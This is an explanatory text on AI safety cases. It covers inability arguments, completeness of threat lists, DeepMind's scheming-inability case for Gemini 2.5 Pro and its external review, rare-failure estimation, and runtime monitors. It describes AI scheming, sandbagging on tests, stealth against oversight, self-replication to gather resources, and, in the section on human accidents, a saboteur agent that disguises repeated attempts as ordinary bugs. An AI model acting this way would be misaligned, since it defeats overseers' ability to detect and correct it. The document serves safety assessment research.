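1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists strategies that a user or the AI system itself could follow to cause harm.
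2. For each strategy, the red team designs a **proxy task**, a safe test that any system capable of the strategy should be able to pass.
3. The developers train the model on examples of the task, in case it has abilities that it doesn't normally show, and confirm that it still fails.
4. They argue that the model will remain incapable for as long as it is in use.

One strategy on the list is for an AI system to copy itself across the internet and earn money until it has substantial resources. The proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online work. A system that can't do this is unlikely to support itself online.

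The tests cover only the strategies on the list, so the argument needs a claim that the list is complete. Clymer and colleagues word this claim cautiously, saying that the red team must be "sufficiently competitive" with users and AI systems at finding harmful strategies. They acknowledge that this could be difficult to justify, because red teams will inevitably miss some strategies. For example, users may later write better **scaffolding**, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and the same model may then pass tests it used to fail.

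Clymer and colleagues propose a margin of safety to allow for strategies missing from the list. If a model fails even much easier versions of the proxy tasks, it would probably fail at unlisted strategies too. GPT-2, for example, was so weak that an incomplete list hardly mattered. But the margin shrinks as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that any AI system able to do half of the intellectual work in a large economy would have some of the dangerous abilities on their list, so inability arguments would no longer work.

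### Lists closed by logic and lists closed by search

Some lists are complete by definition. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses one in AISI's template for arguing that a model can't make cyberattacks significantly worse. It divides attacks into conventional ones, which resemble a known type of attack, and novel ones, which don't. Every attack belongs to one of these groups, so the argument needs no evidence that the division is complete.

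The template next divides conventional attacks by attacker, method and target. In one entry, a person with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in a country's critical infrastructure. Experts have to compile this list, so logic doesn't guarantee it is complete. Governments also keep some methods of attack secret.

Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest routes to harm, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for the model. A model could fail at a simple task, such as clicking through a website, and still find flaws in code that most experts would miss.

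A logically complete list has a different weakness, because one of its entries may contain everything nobody has thought of. The shop could divide the people who receive refunds into real customers and everyone else. This list is complete, but the shop could still fail to realize that "everyone else" includes a thief with a parcel label. Similarly, developers can't write a test for a type of attack that nobody has imagined. The template therefore relies on the developer to watch for novel attacks after release and withdraw the model if necessary. Goemans and colleagues admit that an attack might do its damage before the developer can respond.

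Feakins and colleagues criticise this part of the template for using evidence of monitoring to support the claim that the model "poses no risk" of novel attacks, without an argument to connect them. The criticism is fair because monitoring can limit the damage from a new kind of attack but can't show that there won't be one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues add that any weakness in the monitoring needs its own risk assessment, which would require some idea of attacks that nobody has foreseen.

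Some lists look logically complete but aren't. The template gives two reasons why a test might underestimate a model. Either the testers didn't try hard enough, or the model was **sandbagging**, which means deliberately doing badly. But careful testers using the best available methods could also fail to bring out an ability in a model that isn't hiding anything. Goemans and colleagues state that they assume these two reasons are the only important ones. They describe uncertainty about completeness as "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases".

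### Checking a list for omissions

Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to work out how much confidence the cyber template deserves. They recommend several ways to find what a list has left out:

- **Write down every completeness claim.** Reviewers can challenge "these are all the relevant attackers" much more easily if it appears as a separate statement.
- **Look for defeaters in three rounds.** The authors of the safety case go first, then colleagues who didn't work on it, then outsiders. The authors revise the argument after each round.
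- **Hold a pre-mortem.** The team imagines that the safety case has failed and asks for the most likely reason.
- **Use a checklist of common gaps.** Theirs covers interactions with other systems, unknown types of attacker, and separate safety cases with incompatible assumptions. It also suggests including at least one threat that nobody discusses in the published research.

They expect whoever writes a safety case to be biased towards finding the system safe. The challengers' job is to find flaws, which biases them the other way, so the two biases should partly cancel out.

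These checks can find omissions, but they can't show that none remain. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also calculated how certain each part of an argument has to be. They took a small piece of the template with seven components, all of which must hold, and treated the components as independent. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, we need 99.3% confidence in each component:

0.993^7 ≈ 0.95

A full safety case has many more than seven components. If one of them is the claim that "we have listed every important route to harm", few experts could honestly be more than 99% confident in it.

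Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that developers should list the routes to harm separately from the safety case, by tracing each chain of events from hazard to harm and estimating how likely it is and how severe the harm would be. The results would then serve as evidence in the safety case. They add that a model's test score is only one input to these estimates, because the risk depends just as much on who wants to cause harm and how well the target is protected.

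### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for using the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model internally. They argued that the model was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm through **scheming**, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. A scheming model might sabotage the company's code, research or decisions.

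Nobody could list every possible act of sabotage, so DeepMind argued that they all require the same two abilities. One is **stealth**, the ability to act without the people and programs overseeing the model noticing. The other is **situational awareness**, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and using them to pursue a goal. The argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
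- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both branches are true, the conclusion follows. The first branch now contains the completeness claim, so it has to hold for every route to severe harm, including routes nobody has thought of.

DeepMind supported the stealth requirement by comparing the model to an employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It cited expert consensus to support the situational awareness requirement.

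The evidence for the second branch came from tests. Five measured stealth, for example by checking whether the model could cover its tracks or get forbidden content past an automated filter. Another 11 measured situational awareness. In most of these, the model could complete its task only if it realised it had to change a configuration file.

The second branch may have less margin for error than it seems to, even though the model needs to lack only one of the abilities. If each finding had a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But both findings rest on the same kind of test, so the errors may not be independent. A model that deliberately did badly on the tests would make both findings wrong at once. It would need some situational awareness to do this, so the tests are least reliable for a model that has the ability they are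 meant to detect.

### What the external reviewers did

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) is a detailed critique that six people each worked on for about one day a week over three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had the chance to comment on a draft.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Two of them then went through the argument step by step, taking one branch each and criticising each other's findings. The team also compiled its own list of routes to harm and wrote three "counter-cases", arguments that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion.

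To define what the claim covered, they modelled the system as a company might really use it. The system has 11 components, including the software that gives the language model tools and memory, the access controls, the monitors and the human reviewers. DeepMind tested only the language model. The other components could make up for abilities the language model lacks, for instance if its instructions contain information it couldn't have worked out by itself. An agent could also combine steps that each look harmless into a harmful sequence.

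Some of the reviewers' routes need neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one, a researcher tests an agent in an environment that mistakenly has unrestricted internet access and a powerful account. In another, a coding agent changes some settings, a colleague approves the change, and a normal rise in traffic then brings down a cloud service used by hospitals and airlines. The second example contradicts the wording of DeepMind's main claim, which was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". It doesn't contradict a claim about scheming, because an agent could cause this outage without scheming.

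The reviewers also found the test results to be weaker evidence than they appear. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests check for the same insight about a configuration file, so the 11 amount to roughly three different tests. Two of the five stealth tests gave weak evidence against DeepMind's conclusion. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection, though this measures persuasion more than stealth. Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on these tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about real use.

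An outside team praised the safety case as unusually explicit but still doubled the number of known doubts about it. The team's appendix lists 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already pointed out. We can't use the overlap to estimate how many doubts are still missing, because that requires two teams working independently, and the reviewers had read DeepMind's list before they made theirs.

The reviewers judged the argument by the standard for a real deployment decision. They couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or had published it only as research. Some of their criticisms, such as that it lacks numerical risk targets, would matter much less for a research paper.

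### Do human accidents refute a claim about scheming?

The reviewers' most striking objection concerns the comparison with employees. DeepMind's argument includes the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers give two counterexamples:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The estimated cost was $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
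- On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

Nobody at either company was hiding anything. In each case, one bad change got through the usual checks.

Whether these accidents count as severe harm depends on the definition. The reviewers define it as losses of more than $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, so the Knight Capital loss falls below their own threshold. DeepMind's safety case doesn't define severe harm, but another DeepMind paper describes it as harm that significantly affects humanity and leaves the exact threshold to society. By that standard, even the CrowdStrike outage might not qualify.

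If the outage does qualify, it refutes the premise as worded, because people under ordinary oversight caused it. But an argument about scheming needs only a narrower premise, that people who *intend* severe harm can't cause it without exceptional stealth. An accident is weaker evidence against that, because a saboteur risks being caught and dismissed, while an honest employee who makes a mistake usually gets another chance.

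Suppose a company's checks stop 999 out of every 1,000 dangerous changes. Among thousands of honest employees, someone will eventually cause an accident. A saboteur who is caught at the first failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. But if each failed attempt looks like an ordinary bug, the saboteur can keep trying. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

An AI agent that writes code all day could make 1,000 attempts quickly. It would need some stealth to make sabotage look like a bug, but probably not as much as the most skilled humans have. The accidents therefore cast doubt on the very high level of stealth that DeepMind assumed was necessary, though they don't show that a scheming model could do without stealth. The case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked enough stealth depends on DeepMind's assumption.

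The reviewers mention a better counterexample only briefly. In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion (well above $1 billion) because Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader, had deliberately made unauthorised trades and concealed them with fictitious ones. The bank's staff had failed to follow up dozens of warnings. No example could count against the premise if DeepMind replied that anyone who deceives a major bank for so long must be exceptionally skilled, because success would then be proof of exceptional skill.

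As the reviewers understood it, DeepMind worded its main claim broadly on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The claim covers unintended harm, so an accident under ordinary oversight is a fair counterexample. DeepMind had also acknowledged that an AI system might act faster than its overseers, have more opportunities to cause harm than an employee, and face weaker oversight, but it still expected its argument to hold in the near future.

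Two of the reviewers took part in a follow-up study, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), in which the team tried to reuse DeepMind's argument for an imaginary robot manufacturer. The team concluded that it isn't really an inability argument, because it assumes that someone is overseeing the model. A manufacturer that buys the model doesn't get DeepMind's oversight with it. The team also reported risks missing from its first list, even though its members had more practice than most at finding gaps in such lists.

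According to the follow-up study, inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable models. The study cites a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI agent showed stealth and situational awareness. Developers of such models will need other arguments, but safety cases based on oversight also depend on a list of what the model might try.

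## What supports the parts left out, and how long does the argument last?

The proof about the refund agent shows that there is a limit on how many refunds a customer can get. It doesn't show that the agent's replies are accurate or that the agent still can't access the payment password. The shop has to support claims like these with tests and measurements. It also has to check that the proof still describes the agent it is running, because developers often change an agent's tools, prompts and model.

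### What a clean test record supports

Suppose the shop tests the agent on n conversations and finds no false statement about a product in any of them. If the agent fails with probability p in each conversation, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, we can rule out every failure rate that would have made this record less than 5% likely. The highest rate we can't rule out satisfies:

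(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is very close to p = 3/n. So 3,000 conversations without a failure support a claim that the agent fails at most 0.1% of the time, and a claim that it fails at most once in a million conversations needs about 3 million. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%.

The rule assumes that the test conversations are independent and come from the same mix the agent will meet in use. If the shop runs 30 scripts 100 times each, and each script always has the same outcome, it has done only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10%.

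### Why testing can't reach the lowest rates

Aviation regulators generally require catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, a test to show this would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, concludes that statistical methods can't establish such rates.

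Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, also rejected two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but this still takes too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that a disaster requires more than one version to fail at once. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion hours. But if the same difficult inputs defeat both, they could fail together as often as once in 100,000 hours. Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates.

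Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. Their *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* argues that the reliability people require of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can achieve or demonstrate. A short calculation shows how little a clean record tells us about a longer future. If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after n clean runs the chance that the next n are also clean is:

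(n + 1)/(2n + 1) ≈ ½

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while another part acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ordinary testing can still support a target of one in 1,000, but not one in a billion. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

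### When the inputs change

Suppose one customer in 10,000 claims that a manager has promised a discount, and the agent always wrongly confirms it. The shop has a 74% chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 test conversations. It would then report a failure rate of at most 0.1%, which is correct for the customers it sampled from, since their true rate is 0.01%. But if someone posts the trick online and every visitor tries it, the failure rate rises to 100%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

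Even innocent rewording can make a harmful answer much more likely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. When they asked Phi-4, a small open model, for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million, but at 19% for one paraphrase of the request.

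The number of attempts matters as well. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model. The model's single most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Testing each question once can therefore miss failures that are likely to appear when many people ask the same thing.

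*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict rare failures from small tests. The researchers estimate how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, take the ten most dangerous questions, and extrapolate to the most dangerous question in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Their forecasts for the most dangerous question were too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that the questions people ask once the system is in use come from the same source as the test questions, so it can't predict what happens when an attacker finds a new kind of question.

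### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

**Importance sampling** makes a rare failure common and then corrects for the change. Researchers alter the model so that it fails often, sample its outputs, and give each failure a weight:

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

Suppose the original model gives a particular forbidden reply once in a million attempts, and the altered model gives it 10% of the time. A thousand samples from the altered model contain about 100 of these replies, each with a weight of 0.00001. The estimate is 100 × 0.00001 ÷ 1,000, which is one in a million. With the original model, we would need a million samples on average to see the reply once.

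Angell and colleagues added a fixed pattern to their models' internal activity, which made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. They used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and got matching estimates for probabilities down to about one in 10,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by retraining the model to produce the rare event. They tested the method on GPT-2 and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, using events as rare as one in a billion. For one group of events on GPT-2, with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, about 1,100 samples were enough to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even after accounting for retraining, the method was more than 800 times as efficient for these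 events.

Yang and colleagues also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which searches by making small changes to outputs it has already found. The method worked for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

Most of the events in these experiments were simple, such as whether a given word appears in the next 50 tokens. The team chose them because their true probability can be calculated another way. An agent deleting a customer's records is a much harder case, because the altered model needs a signal that guides it towards that failure before it has ever produced it.

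Importance sampling can also be badly wrong without warning. Suppose the agent can leak a password in two ways, one with a probability of one in a million and the other nine in a million. If the altered model makes only the less likely way common, 1,000 samples from it will almost certainly contain no example of the other. The estimate is then one in a million, a tenth of the true figure. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual measure of an estimate's stability can look good even then. Their method gives a best guess, and the true rate could be much higher.

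*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for a related problem, estimating how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular word. Methods that search through possible texts often found no example of the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero. Another method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activity, tended to overestimate how often they happen. An estimate of zero can't support a claim that something never happens, so the method that overestimates is usually better for a safety case.

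All these methods except the forecasts need access to the model's internal numbers. A shop that rents a model from a provider can use them only if the provider runs them for it.

### Learning a Markov chain from recorded runs

An agent's behaviour can also be summarised as a Markov chain without querying the model in every state. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that learns the chain from recordings of the agent at work. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor works as follows:

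1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, here whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether ten minutes have passed. Each possible combination of answers is a state.
2. A program counts how often the agent moves from one state to another. In 184 recorded steps from "stove off, agent in the kitchen", the stove came on 31 times, which gives a probability of 17%.
3. While the agent works, a model checker uses the chain to calculate the probability that it will stay safe from its current state.
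4. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The table shows results for household tasks in a simulator, with an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| Monitor | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warns below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stops below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |

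The warning left the agent safer and more useful than stopping at 50% did. But the agent can ignore a warning, so this monitor isn't a reference monitor.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated self-driving car. With a threshold of 30%, the monitor warned of every violation and raised no false alarms on safe drives. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, and the shortest is too late to be useful. The longest warning in the study, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 70%, and at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

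The method guarantees that, with enough recordings, there is a 95% chance that the calculated probability of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the true one. This takes 185 to 1,016 recordings for the driving tasks. A stronger version of the guarantee takes 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. The experiments used only 30 recordings per task, to find out whether the monitor was useful with little data. The results are evidence that it can be, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the chains tested.

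Even with enough recordings, an error of 10 percentage points is far too large for a claim about rare failures. If the fire risk estimated from the chain is 1%, the true risk could be 11%.

A learned chain can also lack a step because the agent never took it in a recording. To prevent this, the household version adds one imaginary observation to every step the expert considers possible. If the agent has left a state 100 times and never taken one of three possible steps, the chain gives that step a probability of 1/103. The driving version gives unseen steps a probability of zero, because the correction would have required far too many recordings.

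The guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by a poor choice of facts to include in the state. The chain assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. If the robot is more likely to forget the stove after three interruptions, and the state doesn't include interruptions, the calculated risk can be wrong however many recordings the program has.

### Combining a proof with tests

A proof can make up for a component that nobody can test thoroughly enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that when engineers have only weak evidence for one component, the design generally needs another to compensate, such as a guard backed by strong evidence. In the refund agent, the language model is the component with weak evidence, and the monitor is the guard.

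Suppose tests show that the model requests a forbidden refund in at most one conversation in 1,000, and the shop is 99% sure that the monitor is perfect. A forbidden refund requires both a bad request and a faulty monitor, so its probability in any one conversation is at most:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

We can't usually multiply the failure rates of two tested components in this way, because the same inputs may make both fail. It works here because a perfect monitor blocks every forbidden request, including the difficult ones. We only need to assume that the model's failure rate is no higher if the monitor has a fault.

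The result, one in 100,000, is an average over two possibilities. In a million conversations, there is a 99% chance of no forbidden refunds and a 1% chance that there could be about 1,000.

A thief who finds a message that always persuades the model raises the first number from 0.001 to 1. The bound on the risk then rises to 1%, which is the shop's doubt about the monitor. Against an attacker who can choose the inputs, the tests of the model add almost nothing to the argument, which depends on the monitor and the assumptions behind its proof.

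### Giving each assumption its own evidence

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends stating exactly what a system is supposed to guarantee and under what conditions, because no system is dependable in every respect. For a proof, this means writing down each assumption as a separate claim that someone can check.

The history of aviation suggests that the effort should go here. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that missed a hazard or handled it badly. Their main example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor.

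The table lists three assumptions behind the refund proof. The probabilities are invented for the example.

| Assumption | Evidence before release | Check during operation | Chance of violation in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refund goes through the monitor | Search for passwords the agent could read | Compare the payment company's records with the monitor's every night | 0.5% |
| The refund count is correct | Proof of the counting code, including simultaneous requests | Recount from the payment records | 0.2% |
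| The running software is the version in the proof | Record of how the shop built and installed it | Compare its digital fingerprint at every start | 0.1% |

The chance that at least one assumption fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, 0.8%. This limit holds even if one cause, such as a careless administrator, could violate several assumptions at once.

The shop also faces a risk that remains when all three hold. For example, the payment company might send a permitted refund to the wrong card. If past records put the chance of this at 0.2% a year, the total risk of a wrong payment is at most:

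0.8% + 0.2% = 1%

This calculation assumes the worst case, in which every violated assumption leads to a wrong payment. It also shows where more work would help. Halving the risk of a wrong card would reduce the total only to 0.9%, but moving the password to a separate machine might reduce the first number in the table to 0.1% and the total to 0.6%.

The nightly comparison can't prevent a bypass, but it limits a thief to about a day of exploiting one. Some assumptions have no such check. If the processor has a design fault or the solver has a bug, the shop may see nothing unusual until money is missing.

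Most of these probabilities come from expert judgment, and the experts may be wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study how to make cautious claims when an expert has doubts. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a million uses. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next use is:

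0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.01

The expert's 1% doubt outweighs the claim by a factor of about 10,000, so better test results for the system would barely change the answer unless they also reduced that doubt.

### What an update invalidates

A safety argument applies to one version of a system in one setting. When something changes, the developer has to work out which steps of the argument relied on it. The table compares a proof that holds whatever the model does with one based on querying the model in every state it can reach.

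| Change | Proof that covers any model behaviour | Proof by querying the model |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Still valid | Invalid until someone repeats every query |
| New prompt wording | Still valid | Invalid until someone repeats every query |
| New tool | Needs a check of the new tool's effects | Needs a new search |
| Wider permissions | Needs new evidence that nothing bypasses the monitor | Needs a new search if new states become reachable |
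| New memory store | Still valid if the store can't affect the monitor or its records | Often impossible to repeat, because different memories create different prompts |

A new tool doesn't invalidate the checks of the old ones as long as the safe set stays the same. Suppose the shop adds a tool that merges two accounts belonging to the same customer. The earlier checks of "verify", "escalate" and "refund" are still valid. But if each account has already received two refunds, the merged account has four, so the new tool takes the system out of the safe set. The shop can add the tool only if the monitor blocks such mergers.

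A model update can still weaken the evidence for the first proof's assumptions. If the developer tested the monitor by having a language model attack it, as Sistla and colleagues did, a stronger model might find a successful attack that the earlier one missed. The developer should therefore repeat the attacks with the new model.

Tests of a model's behaviour apply only to the version tested. If a provider releases a new version every week, a shop that wants to support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a million needs 3 million conversations without a failure every week, or about five every second. Results from the old version may suggest what to expect, but the shop can count them towards the bound only if it has evidence that the new version is no worse.

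The argument can also expire even if nobody changes the software. Thieves learn new tricks, customers start using the agent for other purposes, and the payment company changes its rules. A safety case therefore needs a review date as well as a list of changes that trigger a review.

### Safety cases that change with the system

Because providers can update models without notice, Lee and colleagues propose connecting each claim in a safety case to current measurements. One tool would build the case and update it after every test, another would let a regulator or independent assessor check it, and a shared registry would keep the approved versions.

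In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes storing each claim as a small record that contains a result, how it was measured, the conditions under which it holds, and a digital fingerprint of the file it describes. If a developer changes even one character of that file, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the old result doesn't carry over automatically. Broader claims depend on narrower ones. In one example, a system that answers questions from a set of documents counts as truthful only if the documents have passed an accuracy check and the search finds the relevant ones often enough. Before each release, a program checks the claims against the developer's policy and blocks the release if any required claim is missing or too weak.

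The rules for combining claims need as much care as the claims. Zhao gives the example of two image classifiers that vote, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The suggested "conservative" rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. But if each score is the share of images on which that classifier withstands an attack, both may withstand it on only 40% of images. On the rest, an attacker may be able to force at least a tie, so the guaranteed score is 0.4.

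An automatic check is also only as strict as the policy it enforces. One of Zhao's sample policies requires a score above 0.95 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. If this score is the share of attacks that fail, a release could pass while almost one attack in 20 succeeds. Recording this result alongside a mathematical proof doesn't make it stronger evidence.

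Fingerprints work for files that the developer controls. A shop that rents a model has no file to fingerprint, and if the provider changes the model behind the same name, every record in the shop's safety case can still appear valid. The shop can ask the provider for a fixed version and notice of changes, and it can send a standard set of test questions every day to look for differences in the answers. These tests can reveal a change but can't show that none has occurred, so any claim that depends on that model also depends on the provider's assurance that it hasn't changed.
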